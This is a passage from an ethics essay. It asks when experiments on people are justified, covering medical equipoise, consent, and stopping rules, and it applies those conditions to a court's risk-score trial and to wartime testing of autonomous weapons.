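Some ways of gathering evidence are wrong even if the evidence is useful. Douglas points out that experimenting on people without their consent is wrong because of what it does to them, however accurate the results are. Medical ethics usually requires genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better (equipoise). An individual doctor may have a hunch, but if the profession already knew the answer, doctors would knowingly be giving some patients in the trial worse care. Patients should also be able to refuse, and somebody must be able to stop the trial if one group does much worse.

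Researchers need to write down in advance the rule for stopping a trial. When there is no real difference, researchers who check the results five times and stop as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level have about a 14% chance of announcing one. A stricter limit at each check solves this problem, but more people may then receive the worse treatment before the trial stops, so the choice of limit is another case of inductive risk.

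Medicine can often meet these conditions. Patients can decline to take part, doctors record what happens, and an independent committee can review the results during the trial. Courts can meet some of them. In Dane County, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the score would help, and the judge still made every decision. Consent is harder because someone in custody is poorly placed to refuse. The arrestees also did not know whether the judge had seen the score. A court can partly make up for this by announcing the experiment publicly and letting defence lawyers challenge any decision.

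A wartime trial of an autonomous weapon can meet the condition of uncertainty, but hardly any of the other conditions that justify a trial. Civilians on the other side cannot consent to it, and they often cannot leave the area. The army that runs the trial may not learn whom it killed by mistake, so it may not know when to stop. People who hold the absolute form of the dignity objection would also reject the trial, because they think it is wrong to assign any killing to a machine, even when it is unclear whether machines or humans would kill fewer people.

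Armies can still run trials that kill nobody. They can give soldiers and machines the same pictures, stage exercises, or run a system alongside the people who decide without showing them its output. They could also randomise the use of software that can only stop an attack. Civilians would have little reason to object to that, and the soldiers who might face more danger have at least accepted some risk by joining an army. But enemies may save their best tricks for war, so a machine that would fail disastrously in war could pass a peacetime trial almost as often as a good one.
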